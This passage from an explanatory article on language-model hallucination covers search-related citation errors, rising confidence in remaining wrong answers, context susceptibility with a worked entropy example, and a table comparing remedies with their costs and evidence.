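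With search, the models largely stopped inventing papers but still credited real papers with claims they don't contain, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Some of these claims may be true but misattributed, and others come from misreading a document rather than fabricating an answer from memory. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

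Search can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 3B on Google search questions. Its accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training to use a search tool. But on questions that every version got wrong, its average stated confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Running code had the opposite effect on math problems, perhaps because a program's output is less ambiguous than a web page. Rewarding high confidence in right answers and penalizing it in wrong ones cut search models' calibration error by up to 68%.

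Even a correct passage helps only if the model uses it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how easily a short statement in the prompt changes a model's answer. They put 600 statements, many of them false, before questions about real and invented subjects. A subject's susceptibility is

entropy of the answers over all statements − average entropy of the answers given each statement

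Suppose half the statements place the composer's birth in Graz and half in Linz. If the model always repeats the city in the statement, its answers split evenly between the two cities overall, but each statement determines the answer, so the susceptibility is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it answers "Vienna" every time, the susceptibility is zero.

Pythia 6.9B, an open base model, was significantly less susceptible to a supplied passage when the subject was real than when it was invented, for 73 of 122 open questions and 61 of 122 yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and the answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). A passage may therefore have the least effect where a strong association has produced a confident error, although the same resistance is useful when the passage is wrong.

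This result may not hold for current models, since the four models Hu and colleagues tested made almost no errors when the prompt included both scientists' profiles. But the profiles mostly agreed with what the models had already learned, so this doesn't directly test resistance.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Errors it reaches | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a penalty for wrong answers | Guesses with a wide spread | Some right answers lost; models still answer too often | Kalai and colleagues: GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored higher when the prompt stated the penalty |
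| Training a model to abstain when its confidence is low | Guesses with a wide spread | 17 to 27 right answers lost per 100 questions | Asaria and colleagues: no detectable difference from training with an answer key |
| Training a selector to release or withhold answers | Guesses, and probably some confident errors | Thousands of labeled answers; at least 19 right answers lost per 100 questions; poor results on a new set of questions | Terven and colleagues: on TriviaQA, more answers and a smaller share of them wrong than with calibrated P(True) |
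| Probing the model's hidden states | Invented names and dates, and some confident errors | Labeled data and access to the model's internals; about half the right answers lost if the probe triggers abstention | Obeso and colleagues: AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on long replies |
| Adding a probe on a second model | Confident errors the second model doesn't share | Running a second model on every answer | Tan and colleagues: AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on self-consistent errors |
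| Searching the web | Facts the corpus lacks or the model hasn't learned | Extra time; claims the sources don't support; higher confidence in the remaining errors | Fan and colleagues: hallucination rate down from 60% to 30% for Opus 4.5 |
| Repeating selected facts in training | Facts the corpus states too rarely | Worse calibration; more fabrication in some models | Miao and Kearns: about 40% less fabrication in one small model |
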